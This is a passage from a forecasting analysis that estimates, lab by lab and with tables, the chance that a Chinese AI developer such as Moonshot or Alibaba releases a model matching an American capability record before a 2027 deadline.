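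K3.1 Pro is a reason for a higher forecast. Its Progress Index score lies between those of Fable 5 (at least 323) and Fable 5.2 (368). A straight line between their ECI scores would put K3.1 Pro between 162.5 and 166, depending on Fable 5's exact score. If K3.1 Pro is at 165 and Moonshot gains 12 points a year, the company will reach 174 in late July 2027, which leaves only about six weeks to release such a model before the deadline. If K3.1 Pro is at 163, the same rate of progress will miss the deadline by two or three weeks.

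*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further post-training and no new pre-training. The release of K3.1 Pro is therefore not evidence that Moonshot can soon train a much stronger base model. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips, it may have to wait twice as long between major releases.

### Adding the labs together

Next, the forecaster estimates each lab's chance and decides how much the labs' results depend on shared conditions. The main shared condition here is whether Chinese labs keep most of their access to foreign chips and American models. The forecaster gives this a 50 percent chance, in line with the earlier example in which each kind of access had a 70 percent chance of lasting.

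| Lab | Chance if access continues | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Alibaba | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 3% | 10% |
| Z.ai | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| All other Chinese labs combined | 8% | 2% | 5% |

These chances are judgements. Moonshot gets the highest chance because of K3.1 Pro. Alibaba and DeepSeek would have to gain about 18 points within 13 months of their August 2026 releases, well above the usual Chinese pace. The last row allows for a surprise from a company such as ByteDance, whose best models have no ECI score.

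A quiet period in the autumn is some evidence of a shared cause. 佘 describes more than two months without a major Chinese release before K3.1 Pro, while American companies and agencies were acting against distillation. If five labs each released a major model every six months at unrelated times, the chance of no release in a given two-month period would be (2/3)^5, or 13 percent.

But 佘 wrote about the lull because it had already happened. The five leading labs had all released models between June and mid-August, so a gap afterwards was likely even without a shared problem.

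The chance that at least one lab succeeds is 72 percent if access continues and 19 percent if it doesn't. The average is 45 percent, compared with 50 percent if the labs were independent.

The forecaster then has to lower the estimate, because a Chinese lab might build a good enough model but keep it private, or wait for government approval until after the deadline. A model might also lack the four benchmark results that the ECI requires. Taking off a tenth for the release problems and a twentieth of the remainder for missing scores gives 39 percent. Unreleased American models don't matter for this question because the target is a model that is already public.

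Fable 5.2's score could also change. A record score is more likely than most to include some good luck, so new results may bring it down. That would help every Chinese lab at once. This possibility justifies widening the forecast's range more than moving its central estimate.

The lab-by-lab calculation gives 39 percent, and the past record gives 20 percent. The calculation deserves more weight because it uses newer information, so a reasonable final forecast is about 35 percent. Forecasters who judge the labs or their access differently could reasonably choose a figure between 20 and 55 percent.

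### How far the number of labs moves the answer

The same estimates show what each additional lab contributes, before the deductions for release and scoring.

| Labs included | Chance of success if labs are independent | With the shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 30% | 30% |
| + Alibaba | 38% | 37% |
| + DeepSeek | 45% | 41% |
| + Z.ai | 47% | 43% |
| + all others | 50% | 45% |
| + five new labs as strong as Z.ai | 61% | 53% |

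Counting only Moonshot would understate China's chances by about 15 percentage points. Counting the first three labs reduces the error to four points, so the exact list matters little after that.

The forecast depends more on which labs are on the list than on how many there are. Removing Moonshot lowers the chance from 45 to 27 percent, a bigger change than adding five labs like Z.ai would make. News about access would change the forecast even more, to either 72 or 19 percent.

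The past records show the same pattern. Moonshot and Alibaba would each have matched seven of the ten American records within nine months, and together they would have matched nine. Adding DeepSeek and Z.ai keeps the total at nine but shortens the average wait from 6.9 to 6.5 months.
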